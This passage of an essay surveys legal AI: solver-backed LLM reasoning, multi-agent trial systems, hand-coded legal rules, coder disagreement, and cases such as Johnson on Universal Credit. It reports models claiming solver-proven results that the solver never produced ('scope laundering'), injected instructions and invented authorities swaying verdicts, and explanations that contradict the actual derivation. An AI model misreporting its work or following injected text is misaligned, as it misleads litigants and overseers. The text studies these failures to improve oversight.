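$$\forall x\,\bigl(D(x) \to A(x)\bigr).$$

With this added, the solver can no longer find a counterexample, and the claim follows.

This was a common problem. When Wang and colleagues relabelled existing examples according to strict logic, 71 changed from "establishes" to "neither". Two annotators trained in logic also had difficulty. They agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause was enough to establish a claim.

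The solver's answer reveals a hidden step, though one could also see it as a failure because it misses something any competent lawyer would understand. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, and asking a lawyer whether to accept them. If the lawyer accepts the one about purposes, it becomes a stated reason, and the other party can object that the merger talks prove it false.

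The model could also supply the assumptions itself, as the researchers' prompt asked it to do, but it may invent some. For a clause that only required the parties to return materials on request, one translation added permissions and duties that were to survive the end of the agreement.

### Reports of a solver's answer

Wang and colleagues compared three main ways of answering the same questions. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it translated the text into logical statements and worked out the answer from them itself. In the third, the Z3 solver computed the answer from those statements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under the strict labels and the share of programs that still didn't work after three rounds of corrections.

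| Model | Answers directly | Reasons over the logic | Solver decides | Unusable programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Every model did better when it reasoned over the logic than when the solver decided. For most models, much of the difference comes from unusable programs, which count as wrong answers. In the DeepSeek cases with a usable program, the solver was right about 59% of the time.

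Claude had no unusable programs, so its gap of 8.5 points needs another explanation. Perhaps it remembered the wording of the contract and filled in what its formulas had left out. That would make its answers more accurate, but a reader would not find the reasons for those answers in the formulas.

The models had instructions to run the solver and report the result. They often reported that a clause established or contradicted a claim, but when the researchers ran the solver, it returned "neither". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". It happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS and 52.5% with Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding invalid inputs. These answers looked like the results of a formal proof that didn't exist, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

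A litigant would find this worse than an ordinary explanation from a language model, because a page of logic looks conclusive. A simple remedy is to have ordinary software run the solver and copy its answer into the decision, without having the model restate it.

### Opposing agents and a judge

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, describe a more elaborate system for Chinese criminal cases, L4L (at first called L4M). It imitates a trial:

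1. A prosecutor agent and a defence agent, both language models, read the same account of the case. Each extracts the facts and statutes that help its side.
2. Another model translates their output into logical statements.
3. Z3 checks which statutes apply and whether the statements are consistent. If they conflict, it returns a small set of conflicting statements, and the agents revise them. This can happen up to three times.
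4. A judge agent, also a language model, receives the solver's results and writes the verdict, the sentence and the reasons.

Having two agents makes it harder for one model's initial output to determine which facts reach the solver. In one real case, Gong Qiang had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets for 1,000 yuan. The prosecutor agent noted that he had reoffended within five years, and the defence agent noted his full confession and the small quantity. The solver kept the statutes on both repeat offending and confession. It then tested the drug trafficking clauses, starting with the most severe, and found that the one for small quantities without serious circumstances applied, which carries up to three years in prison.

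L4L sentenced the defendant to two years and a fine of 10,000 yuan. The real court had given him one year and two months and a fine of 11,000 yuan. Both prison terms are within the solver's range, as six months would be. L4L's two-year term fails the recomputation test because a stranger with the same facts and statutes could derive the three-year limit but not the two years. In principle, L4L chooses the lowest penalty that the sentencing guidelines allow, but the published example doesn't include a guideline that leads to two years.

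So the last step does reopen the gap, at least for the sentence, and the results suggest that the gap can open further. Chen and colleagues counted an output as valid if it was logically consistent and the sentence was within the range set by every statute the system had selected. About 94% of L4L's outputs were valid, but all of them should have been if the solver's result had bound the judge agent.

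Software could compare the judge agent's draft with the solver's result and reject the draft if they conflict. That would bind the agent to the applicable statutes and the range of penalties, but the solver still wouldn't derive the choice of penalty within that range. The system also needs to keep a record of the loop in step 3. Otherwise, if an agent drops an awkward fact because the solver reported a conflict, the final derivation will show no sign of the conflict, and the defendant won't know that the fact had been included.

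In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe the same group's next system, LexGuard. They write that its final judgment comes from the solver "rather than direct LLM generation", but they also list GPT-5.2 as the model used for "final judgment". Either way, the solver contributes a lot. On a combined measure of missed and wrongly chosen statutes for specific offences, where 100 is perfect, LexGuard scored 79. Without the solver it scored 61, below the 70 that GPT-5.2 scored alone.

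They also ran a version of the change test. When they altered a legally relevant fact, such as whether an act was intentional, LexGuard changed its choice of statutes appropriately more often than GPT-5.2 did. They then added material that should have made no difference, such as irrelevant expert opinions, invented authorities and instructions to reach a certain verdict. These attacks succeeded about 50% of the time against LexGuard and 56% against GPT-5.2 alone. Since such material can't alter how Z3 calculates, it must have changed what the agents told the solver or what the system did with the result.

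### A Dutch bankruptcy rule

A system from October 2026 takes the final decision away from the language model completely. Under Dutch law, the person who manages a bankrupt company's affairs can cancel some of its earlier transactions, such as a director selling himself the company car shortly before the bankruptcy. The transaction must have been voluntary and harmed the creditors, and the company must have known or had reason to know that it would harm them. If the company received something in return, the other party must also have known or had reason to know this.

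In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) coded this rule by hand in Catala with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models read the case, look up similar judgments, and supply dates and yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the transaction was voluntary. The Catala program computes the verdict from those inputs.

On ten mostly difficult cases, the system reached the court's verdict in six or seven, depending on the model. The models were good at recognising voluntary transactions but very poor at judging what people knew. Giving them past judgments made little difference to these scores. In one case, GPT-5.5 cited a precedent to explain why a payment was voluntary, but it had given the same answer without any precedents to read, so the citation probably didn't determine the answer, though it may well be correct law.

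In another case, the explanation contradicted the derivation. Dutch law presumes that the parties to certain transactions knew about the harm if the transaction took place less than a year before the bankruptcy. Mistral's model invoked this presumption for a transaction in 2005, although the bankruptcy was in 2009. The Catala program compared the dates and correctly rejected the presumption, but the model's explanation still relied on it. A party who read only the explanation would have prepared an appeal against a ground that played no part in the verdict. Boven and colleagues suggest that better prompting might help. Building the explanation from the derivation, as DataLex does, would be safer.

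Even that wouldn't settle how the models should answer the yes-or-no questions. In a dispute about money that the debtor had passed on to a third party, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same precedent. Gemini applied it by analogy and found that the creditors had suffered harm. GPT-5.5 distinguished it because the payment had only corrected a bank's mistake and, like the court, found no harm. The Catala program would have derived a result from either answer without error.

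## Where can unstated grounds still enter?

People can disagree about a program's inputs, as GPT-5.5 and Gemini did. Before anyone enters an input, other people have made choices that the derivation doesn't show.

The woman with £4,000 in savings who applied for the heating grant might live in the sheltered block with a warden, and might also share a bank account containing £1,600 with her sister. The council's program applies its three conditions correctly, but the result depends on what the conditions mean and how her circumstances are entered.

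| Choice | Version that pays her | Version that refuses her |
|---|---|---|
| What do "savings" include? | Half of a joint account (£4,800 in total) | All of a joint account (£5,600) |
| What can she enter? | Each account and its owners | One total for every account in her name |
| What if she leaves out her type of home? | A clerk phones her | The program assumes she doesn't live at home |
| How does the form ask about her home? | "Do you live in a care home?" | "Does anyone on site provide care or support?" |
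| Is the flat her own home? | Yes, she has a lease and a front door | No, a warden looks in every day |

Most of these versions are defensible, and any one entry in the last column is enough for a refusal. The derivation would then contain "savings: £5,600" or "lives at home: no", and the rest would follow from that. The applicant could see which condition she had failed, but not that somebody had chosen between two readings of it. The program's designer makes the first four choices once, for all applicants, while an official makes the last one for her alone, while looking at her file.

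Universal Credit had a default of this kind. The Law Gazette reports that people living alone on a joint tenancy, often because a partner had left, got help with only half their rent until the department changed the online claims process. A derivation could have shown a flawless calculation from half the rent. (The nationality program's mistake about foundlings also came from how it treated missing information.)

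### Coders given the same provisions

In late 2020, researchers in Australia tested how much trained people differ when they encode the same law. They asked three legally trained research assistants to encode four sections of the Copyright Act, which allow people to use a work without permission for purposes such as study, criticism, satire and news. Each assistant had up to seven and a half hours, and they could not communicate with one another. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair by dividing the number of terms the two had in common by the average number they used.

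The coders began the second week by agreeing on a list of terms in a two-hour meeting, then coded three other sections alone. After each week's comparison, the researchers standardised names and tenses, fixed rules that wouldn't run, and compared the code again.

| | Terms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as written | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, tidied | 40% | 17% |
| Week 2, as written | 58% | 1% |
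| Week 2, tidied | 85% | 39% |

Much of the disagreement in the first row was about names. The last row may still understate the coders' agreement, because different rules can give the same results. For one provision that excludes computer programs, one coder wrote a single rule with the condition "not a computer program", and another wrote a general rule and two more for the exception. The researchers compared the code itself and didn't test how often two versions would decide a case differently.

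Some of the differences mattered legally. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The Act also lists matters that a decision-maker must consider in judging whether a use is fair, and one of the three coders coded them as plain facts instead of duties. A program built on that version could approve a use without any sign that anyone had considered those matters.

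The experiment had only three coders and used different sections each week, so it can't show exactly how much the meeting helped. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, ran a larger one in Italy and concluded more optimistically that legal coding is reliable. They trained about 30 people, most of them lawyers, and selected the 14 who did well on practice tasks. Each coded seven Italian legal texts. Lawyers and non-lawyers then exchanged their work and corrected it, and coded invented cases to run against rules that someone else had written. The error rate on these cases averaged about 6%.

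That figure comes from selected coders who had already corrected one another. Cristani and colleagues expect more errors when the cases are coded by people outside the group that coded the rules, as is normal in a benefits office.

One of their cases also shows what an error rate can miss. Alberto has bullied his brother Mario for years. Mario buys arsenic, mixes it into Alberto's food and kills him. Under the Italian Criminal Code, homicide carries at least 21 years in prison, or life if the killer used poison or acted with premeditation. One participant's encoding lists the bullying and Alberto's rages among the facts, but no rule uses them. The participant also had to supply a rule for premeditation, and wrote that Mario acted with premeditation if he bought arsenic and poisoned Alberto, which leads to life imprisonment. Another participant thought the bullying amounted to provocation,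 a mitigating circumstance that would probably offset the poison but not the premeditation. A reader of the derivation learns that the killing was premeditated, but nobody has argued for the rule behind that conclusion.

### Programmers and law students

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched fifteen teams turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into software. The excerpt covers three kinds of debt that survive bankruptcy: debts from fraud, family support such as child maintenance, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a program that questions debtors and tells them whether the excerpt applies to them.

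The law clearly requires each debt to be considered separately. Only two of the fifteen programs did this properly, one from each type of team. Some stopped once a user reported owing child support, without checking for student loans. The user would get a correct reason about one debt without being told that the program had skipped another. Several computer scientists believed that people could escape a fraud debt by becoming students. One said this didn't seem right but was what the text appeared to mean.

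Adding a law student to the team didn't help much, because the student's knowledge didn't make it into the code. Several law students explained the rule correctly in conversation, but then wrote outlines or flowcharts that didn't specify how to handle someone with several debts. Their partners treated these documents as final. In half of the mixed teams, the law student didn't help test the program.

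The teams handled "undue hardship" very differently. Six of the teams without a law student asked users whether they would suffer it. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, which is about employers, and one left out the exception, so no student loan could ever be cancelled. Five of the six mixed teams started from the tests courts use but made them stricter so that a program could apply them, and the sixth told users to see a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who weren't in poverty.

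The mixed teams chose the stricter rule because it was easier to program, not because anyone set out to be hard on debtors. A derivation from their code would never include ease of programming as a ground.

Escher and colleagues then described an overloaded court and offered to let its clerks use the teams' programs to decide real cases. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists accepted, but none of the six law students did. The participants were students working for an afternoon, and the researchers warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience.

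### French housing benefits

Government programmers have far more time but also far more law to encode. French housing benefits involve six modes of calculation, four formulas and 80 pages of published details, according to a talk by Merigoux (2022), one of Catala's designers. The family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates the benefits with a program called CRISTAL.

Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2023), in *Rules, Computation and Politics*, studied what choices such a program contains. They had no access to CRISTAL's source code, so they wrote their own version from the legal texts and met the ministry officials who draft the housing rules. They identified imprecision, simplification and "invisibilisation" as three kinds of small choice that go unnoticed when developers translate the law into code. In the heating grant, these might be rounding people's savings to the nearest hundred pounds,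 splitting every joint account equally, and leaving out an exception so that the program's users don't know it exists.

The interviews help explain why such choices go unnoticed. None of the officials had an overview of the whole field, and mistakes in the published texts were a normal part of the work. A programmer who finds a mistake has to copy it or quietly correct it, and either way the derivation will seem to come straight from the law.

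The researchers worked from a reconstruction, so their study is better evidence of the choices the law forces on any programmer than of the choices CNAF's programmers made.

### Entering the answer that gives the result

Even a perfect encoding needs inputs. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) divide a case decision into four steps in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*. A court accepts facts on the evidence, decides which factors those facts amount to, uses the factors to resolve the legal issues, and derives the outcome from the issues. They note that researchers have paid less attention to the second step, called fact classification, than to the later ones.

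Their example is the security measures in a trade secret case. Suppose a company locks its front door but not its filing cabinets. Two people can agree on these facts and still enter different factors. Someone who finds the locks adequate enters "security measures", which favours the company, while someone stricter enters "no security measures", which favours the defendant. The researchers corrected this entry in *Space Aero*, one of the cases that the ANGELIC program initially got wrong.

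A decision-maker who wants a particular result can exploit this. The heating grant requires all three conditions, so an official who wants to refuse the woman only has to find one that is open to argument. Her age and her bank balance are hard to dispute, but her type of home is not. An official who wants to help a claimant who fails two conditions would have to falsify both. In general, the more conditions a benefit has, the more chances there are to refuse it. Honest mistakes add up in the same way. If an eligible person must meet ten conditions, and officials enter each one correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, the chance of getting them all right is only

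$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

A dishonest official could even use a good explanation feature, such as DataLex's "What if?" option, to find an answer that leads to a refusal.

The resulting refusal would pass both the recomputation test and the change test, because anyone who starts from "care home" will reach the same verdict, and changing the entry to "own home" will reverse it. To detect the grudge, one has to apply the change test a step earlier and check whether the official would have classified the flat differently if the line about the old refusal had not been in the file. If the official is a language model, a researcher can delete that line and run the model again. The best substitute with a person is to give the two versions of the file to different officials and compare their answers.

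Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, expect something similar on theoretical grounds. Drawing on the sociologist Michel Crozier's work on bureaucracies, they argue that discretion in an algorithmic system collects wherever it is uncertain how the system operates. In a rule-based program, the calculation leaves little room for discretion, so much of it moves to the people who decide the program's inputs.

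### Jerome Frank's fact scepticism

Jerome Frank, an American lawyer who became a federal appeal judge in 1941, made the realist version of this argument. He was a fact sceptic, arguing that even if every rule were perfectly clear, nobody could predict the result of a disputed trial, because nobody can predict what the court will believe. He thought many of his fellow realists had concentrated on the wrong problem. They were rule sceptics, who doubted that the rules in law books explain what appeal courts decide.

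In *Courts on Trial* (1949), he reduced the conventional theory of judging to a formula:

$$R \times F = D.$$

The decision comes from applying the rules to the facts, $F$. These facts are what a judge or jury thinks happened, after hearing witnesses who may be mistaken, prejudiced or lying. An appeal court that has only read the transcript will seldom overturn such a finding.

A judge with a hunch can therefore reach a desired decision $D$ without changing the rules $R$, by working out which facts $F$ would produce it and believing the witnesses who support those facts. The resulting opinion may be logically perfect. A solver fixes $R$ and applies it to $F$ without error, which answers a rule sceptic about that step. Frank's objection about fact-finding still stands, and it may become harder to see, because a formal derivation from bad findings looks more authoritative than a judge's prose.

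Frank's argument is weaker where the parties agree about the facts or a document settles them. The woman's birth certificate proves her age, and her bank can confirm her balance. His argument is strongest where the court has to rely on testimony, such as about what a director knew of the company's debts. The sheltered flat raises a slightly different problem for the heating grant from the one Frank emphasised, since nobody disputes what the building is like, but it gives an official the same opportunity to rely on unstated grounds.

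### Are the choices now easier to control?

A defender of these systems can accept all this and still argue that they are an improvement. An official who decides on paper makes every choice in the heating-grant table afresh for each applicant, and may count joint accounts differently from one applicant to the next. With the program, someone who has never heard of the woman has already made four of the five choices before she applies.

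Structured inputs also make the remaining choice easier to check. If an official has entered "own home" for 38 of the 40 flats in the block and "care home" for the other two, an auditor can search for those two and ask what is different about them. The auditor would have to read all forty decisions if they were written as letters.

The defence is right about this, and it is a strong argument for using such programs where personal bias is the main worry. But settling a question in advance doesn't protect people from a choice that is unfair to everyone. The mixed teams in the bankruptcy experiment had never met a debtor who would use their software, and they still made the law harsher.

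The choices are only partly written down. Code that adds up all of the woman's accounts records the reading somebody chose, but not the other reading or the fact that there was a choice. People also can't document choices they don't notice. The participants in the bankruptcy experiment didn't recognise the errors in their own programs, and the French study was about unnoticed choices.

The code isn't always open to inspection either. CRISTAL's wasn't when the French researchers needed it. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) reports that the tax authority published parts of its program after numerous requests but held back the code that connects the rules. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital rights group, CNAF released the source code of its current scoring algorithm, which is separate from the housing calculation, on 15 January 2026. The release came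 more than a year after campaigners challenged the algorithm in France's highest administrative court in October 2024, too late for a claimant with a few weeks to appeal.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to publish the assumptions. The Australian coders put an asterisk beside each vague term, with a note that a person should interpret it and check the case law. When people can't agree on a reading, Guitton and colleagues suggest that the program contain all the proposed readings and tell users that there is an alternative.

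For the joint account, such a program would calculate the woman's savings as both £4,800 and £5,600. She qualifies under only one of these figures, so an official would have to choose between them and give a reason. A man with £2,000 of his own and £1,000 in a joint account would get the grant on either reading, so nobody would need to review his case. The program would therefore show exactly whom the choice of reading affects. The method gets unwieldy if many terms are in doubt, since ten terms with two readings each give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, versions of the law. Guitton and colleagues propose the method but report no trial of its effects.

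Double coding, in which two teams encode the same law separately and compare results, has caught at least one error. Merigoux and colleagues coded the 27 articles on French family benefits in Catala and compared the program with OpenFisca's version. The results differed because OpenFisca had missed a subtlety, and OpenFisca corrected the error.

Coding a law takes a moderate amount of time. Coders in the Italian experiment needed about four seconds per character, or two hours per page. At that rate, one person would need about 480 hours to code the 435,939 characters of the Italian Criminal Code, and a second version would take another 480. That is little time for a law that affects millions of people, although the estimate leaves out the time needed to resolve disagreements.

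A comparison only reveals mistakes that the two teams don't share. Thirteen of the fifteen bankruptcy programs were wrong, so if one picked two of them at random, the chance that both were wrong would be

$$\frac{13}{15}\times\frac{12}{14}\approx 0.74.$$

Two wrong programs may still disagree, which reveals an error, but several teams had misread the statute in the same way, and comparing programs can't expose a mistake they share. The Australian coders' meeting has a similar weakness. Agreeing on terms made their code more alike, but all three would also have used any bad term they agreed on.

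Software can generate test cases too. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that does this for Catala programs and reports a trial on a Catala version of the French housing benefit rules, which has 19,655 lines, including the legal text. Catala stops with an error when a test makes two exceptions conflict, so that problem can be detected without anyone checking the answer. For most other tests, someone who knows the law has to work out the right answer, and that person may share the programmer's misreading.

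For fact classification, the main remedy is to require a reason for each input. Bench-Capon and Atkinson treat each factor as a claim that the other side can challenge, for instance by asking whether it is present in the case. The woman could then dispute "care home" directly instead of arguing with the verdict. Frank himself saw some value in making judges write out their findings. He observed in a 1942 opinion that a strong impression of the facts often gives way when a judge tries to put it on paper.

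There is little evidence on how well this works in a program. In the Dutch bankruptcy system, one model cited a precedent for an answer it also gave when it had no precedents to read. An official who chooses an entry out of spite can write an equally respectable reason for it.

The requirement would have more effect if each reason also applied to other people. If the official writes that the woman's flat is a care home because a warden looks in every day, the council can add that as a rule, and the program will then refuse the other 39 tenants in the block too. An official with a grudge against one tenant would then need a reason that applies to her flat but not to the one next door.

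## What flexibility and legal judgment are lost?

A council that requires its officials to give reasons that apply equally to other applicants restrains kind officials as well as spiteful ones. Suppose a man of 72 applies for the heating grant with £5,300 in the bank, including £600 that the council has just paid him as compensation for wrongly refusing him the £200 grant in three earlier winters. An official deciding on paper would probably disregard the £600, since otherwise he would lose this year's grant because of the council's earlier mistakes. The program counts the £600, so it refuses him and prints a correct derivation.

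Judges and officials exercise several kinds of judgment that the program can't. They make exceptions when a rule defeats its purpose, decide whether a term covers something its drafters never imagined, weigh standards such as reasonableness, and sometimes settle or change a rule while applying it. A remedy for one of these losses may do nothing for the others.

### Hart's penumbra

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of open texture in 1961. Bench-Capon and Visser quote his description of legal terms as having "a core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of debatable cases" in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is debatable whether it covers a bicycle or a motorised toy car. More careful drafting helps only partly, because drafters can't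 foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in the cases they miss. The heating grant, for example, requires people to live in their own home and not a care home, but the council probably never considered a pensioner who lives on a houseboat or rents her daughter's spare room.

Hart concluded that applying a rule in the penumbra "cannot be a matter of deduction". Some scholars took this as an objection to legal programs in general, because such programs work by deduction. For a system that is faithful by construction, Hart's conclusion means that somebody has to settle the debatable question before the derivation can start.

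In his 1986 attack on legal logic programming, Philip Leith denied that statutes contain clear rules which a programmer can simply extract. This goes further than Hart, whose account leaves a large core of clear cases for a program to decide. Leith argued that a rule looks clear only while lawyers, officials and courts agree on how to read it, and that anyone with enough at stake may challenge that agreement. The programmer is therefore interpreting the law without any authority to do so.

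The Imperial College group replied that they had not tried to model legal reasoning as a whole. Their program worked out the consequences of one reading of the British Nationality Act, which anyone could inspect and correct, and it left vague phrases to the user. The drawback, Bench-Capon and Visser point out, is that the program treats "aged over 65" and "good cause for a late claim" the same way, as questions with definite answers. The vagueness appears only when two users give different answers in similar cases.

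Leith was right that clarity depends on agreement, but people agree on many things. Nobody will dispute that a woman with a 1956 birth certificate is over 66, and a benefits office handles thousands of such questions a day. His argument is a stronger objection to treating a program as the law than to using one.

### Standards

A court applying a standard such as "reasonable care" knows what to consider but must decide how much care is enough. A coder can replace the standard with thresholds and weights, but the program then applies a rule that the coder chose.

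Language models sometimes do something similar without any coder. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 judgments of reasonableness. The models' answers generally tracked people's, but were more uniform and leaned more towards the government and corporations. The models also occasionally treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. The uniformity matters even when the majority answer is right. If 60% of people think a builder's delay was reasonable, the customer has an arguable case, but a model that finds the delay reasonable every time gives the customer no sign of that.

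### A bay in Alaska

Courts also work out what a rule is while they apply it. Anne Gardner's *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning* describes an example from *United States v. Alaska*, a dispute over potentially oil-rich seabed that the US Supreme Court decided in 1997. Gardner, who had written an early program for legal reasoning, worked with the special master the Court appointed to hear the case.

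A state owns the seabed within three miles of its coastline, and a line across the mouth of a bay counts as coastline. Part of the dispute therefore turned on whether southern Harrison Bay was legally a bay. The treaty that defines the term has a general condition and a geometrical one. A bay must be a "well-marked indentation" that contains landlocked waters and is "more than a mere curvature of the coast". It must also be at least as large as a semicircle drawn on the line across its mouth. This mouth was about 12 nautical miles wide, so the minimum area was

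$$\tfrac{1}{2}\pi \times 6^2 \approx 56.5 \text{ square nautical miles.}$$

A program could check that easily, and both sides agreed that the area was large enough. The natural way to code the definition is

$$\text{bay} \iff \text{general condition} \land \text{semicircle test}.$$

Alaska argued that anything that passes the semicircle test automatically meets the general condition, which would make the first half of the formula redundant. Nothing in the grammar suggests this, but Alaska relied on the drafting history, and scholars had raised the same question. The special master reviewed that history, rejected the argument and then had to work out what the general condition required, since it was unclear whether "well-marked indentation" and "more than a mere curvature" were two requirements or one. The master in effect concluded that nobody knew the sentence's logical form, treated its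 phrases as factors, and compared Southern Harrison Bay with five other bays that had two arms. It fell among those with landlocked waters.

A programmer would have had to choose a logical form before the dispute arose, and that choice would have appeared in the derivation as part of the treaty. Case-based programs are somewhat more flexible, because the reason model lets a court distinguish a precedent by a factor that no earlier court has ranked. But somebody has to notice the new factor and add it to the program.

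### Rules that apply themselves

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt sees a more basic difference between text and code. An official or judge has to interpret a written rule before it affects anyone, and the person concerned can argue for another reading. She argues that code-driven law removes this opportunity because it merges making a rule, enforcing it and adjudicating it.

Diver, who wrote for the research project that Hildebrandt leads, argues that people who read two provisions that don't fit together can notice the problem and debate it before anyone acts. Code executes at once, possibly without anyone knowing that something is wrong. Lawyers describe a statute as "always speaking" because courts can apply old words to new circumstances, and Diver worries that coded versions are "never listening". He distinguishes legality, under which citizens help settle what the rules mean,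 from legalism, under which they only obey.

The same applies to front-desk officials. Diver draws on Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats", such as police officers and benefits staff, who have to stay open to the possibility that a case needs fresh thinking. In an automated system, the coders who write the rules also decide which "escape hatches" exist, and therefore when anyone may depart from those rules.

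This argument is strong against code that pays or refuses people automatically, but weaker against a program like DataLex that only advises. A derivation can also make a decision easier to contest because it shows which provision to challenge. But an appeal may take years, and the claimant has to pay rent in the meantime.

### Two wages in one month

In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the English Court of Appeal had to decide what the law requires when a coded rule defeats its own purpose. The case concerned Universal Credit, which tops up low wages. Each claimant has a monthly assessment period that starts on the day of the month when they first became entitled. The computer takes the maximum award and subtracts 63% of the claimant's earnings above a "work allowance". Under regulation 54, it must base those earnings on "the actual amounts received in that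 period".

Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, applied on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. The school paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. When a month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, she was paid early, so two payments could fall in one period and none in the next.

Her maximum award was about £950, and the work allowance in 2018 was £192. For earnings $E$ above the allowance, her award was therefore roughly

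$$950 - 0.63\,(E - 192).$$

| Wages in the period | Earnings | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | £472 | £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two | £944 | £473.76 | £476.24 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

Her actual awards were close to this, at about £750, £480 and over £900. The swings don't cancel out, because two ordinary months bring her £1,547.20 in benefit, while a month with double wages and a month with none bring £1,426.24. She loses £120.96, which is 63% of the allowance, because she can't use the allowance in a month without wages. A claimant with her dates had four periods without wages in 2018, and so lost about £484. Johnson put her loss at £500 a year.

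Three other working mothers brought the same complaint. Katie Stewart's awards ranged from £219 to £1,418. Erin Barrett fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. Claire Woods wanted to be an occupational therapist and needed experience in the National Health Service. Because it pays its staff on the last working day of the month, she became a secretary at a livestock auction instead. The court thought the problem might affect 85,000 claimants.

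In 2019 the High Court tried to solve the problem by interpreting the regulation. It held that earnings "based on" the amounts received need not equal those amounts, so officials could count a wage in the month it belonged to. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading "with some reluctance", because the same words also had to cover bonuses, casual work and lump sums, and Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation. The code therefore agreed with the regulation. A derivation of Johnson's award would have faithfully shown how the code calculated it, and every step would have applied the regulation correctly.

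The remaining question was whether the government could lawfully leave the regulation without an exception. Its barrister accepted that the effect on these women was arbitrary and served no policy, but gave three reasons for keeping the rule as it was:

- The assessment period was a statutory device for capturing income and had never been meant to match a calendar month.
- A system for millions of people needed bright lines, and bright lines always produce some hard cases.
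- The computer had to be able to calculate awards without an official stepping in. The system had already cost £1.3 billion. One official put the cost of changing the calculator at £7.35 million or more, and another spoke of hundreds of millions. Correcting a claim by hand would take an hour and a half.

The court was unconvinced. The government had chosen monthly periods because most people are paid monthly. The regulations contained detailed exceptions, such as one that disregards payments to victims of the 2017 Manchester bombing. Anyone can work out decades ahead which months will end on a weekend. Lady Justice Rose noted that earlier amendments had gone through "without fatally upsetting the computer", and couldn't accept that this one was impossible. Meers's article on the case, *Fatally upsetting the computer*, takes its title from that remark.

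The government's own figures only weakly support its case. If 85,000 people were affected, £7.35 million is about £86 each, less than Johnson lost each time she had an empty month. Correcting every claim once by hand would take 127,500 hours, or roughly 75 people working for a year. The £7.35 million leaves out savings the government would lose through delay, though.

The court held that failing to make an exception was irrational because no reasonable minister would have struck the balance that way. This is a very demanding test in English law, and Lord Justice Underhill stressed that the ruling was narrow. Workable systems may need bright-line rules, and a court shouldn't call one irrational just because it produces "hard, even very hard, results" in some cases. But this problem was common, predictable and severe, and claimants could do nothing to avoid it.

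Hansard's *Universal Credit* (2020) records that the government decided not to appeal and knew of only about 1,000 affected claimants who had disputed their earnings. If the figure of 85,000 is roughly right, that is just over 1%, which supports Diver's worry that people rarely question such a system's output.

### Are language models more flexible?

A language model can read Johnson's whole story, so it might respond to her situation better than a coded formula would. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested a similar idea by giving GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fit precedent.

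Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect. The opposite was true of GPT-4o, as it had been of law students in the same experiment. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. It also reports that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges' decisions 65% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because each judge saw only one version of the case, so there is no way to tell how the same judge would have decided another. Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions.

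Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. The model mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* describes a further experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which state's law should govern a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made none. But some versions of the problem used a flexible standard, under which a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using discretion that the law allows.

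GPT-4o in effect passed the change test, since its verdicts depended on the precedent and not on the defendant's charm. But Posner warned in the lecture that a model's reasons may not be what motivated its decisions. The smaller models that Sadhu and colleagues tested often kept their verdicts when the legal authority changed.

The experiments suggest that rigidity doesn't come from rule-based design alone. GPT-4o was rigid even though nobody had coded the law for it or prevented it from considering the defendant's character. Posner attributes this to models learning from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not from whatever else influenced the judges. If that is right, replacing a coded statute with a language model could lose the derivation without making decisions much more merciful.

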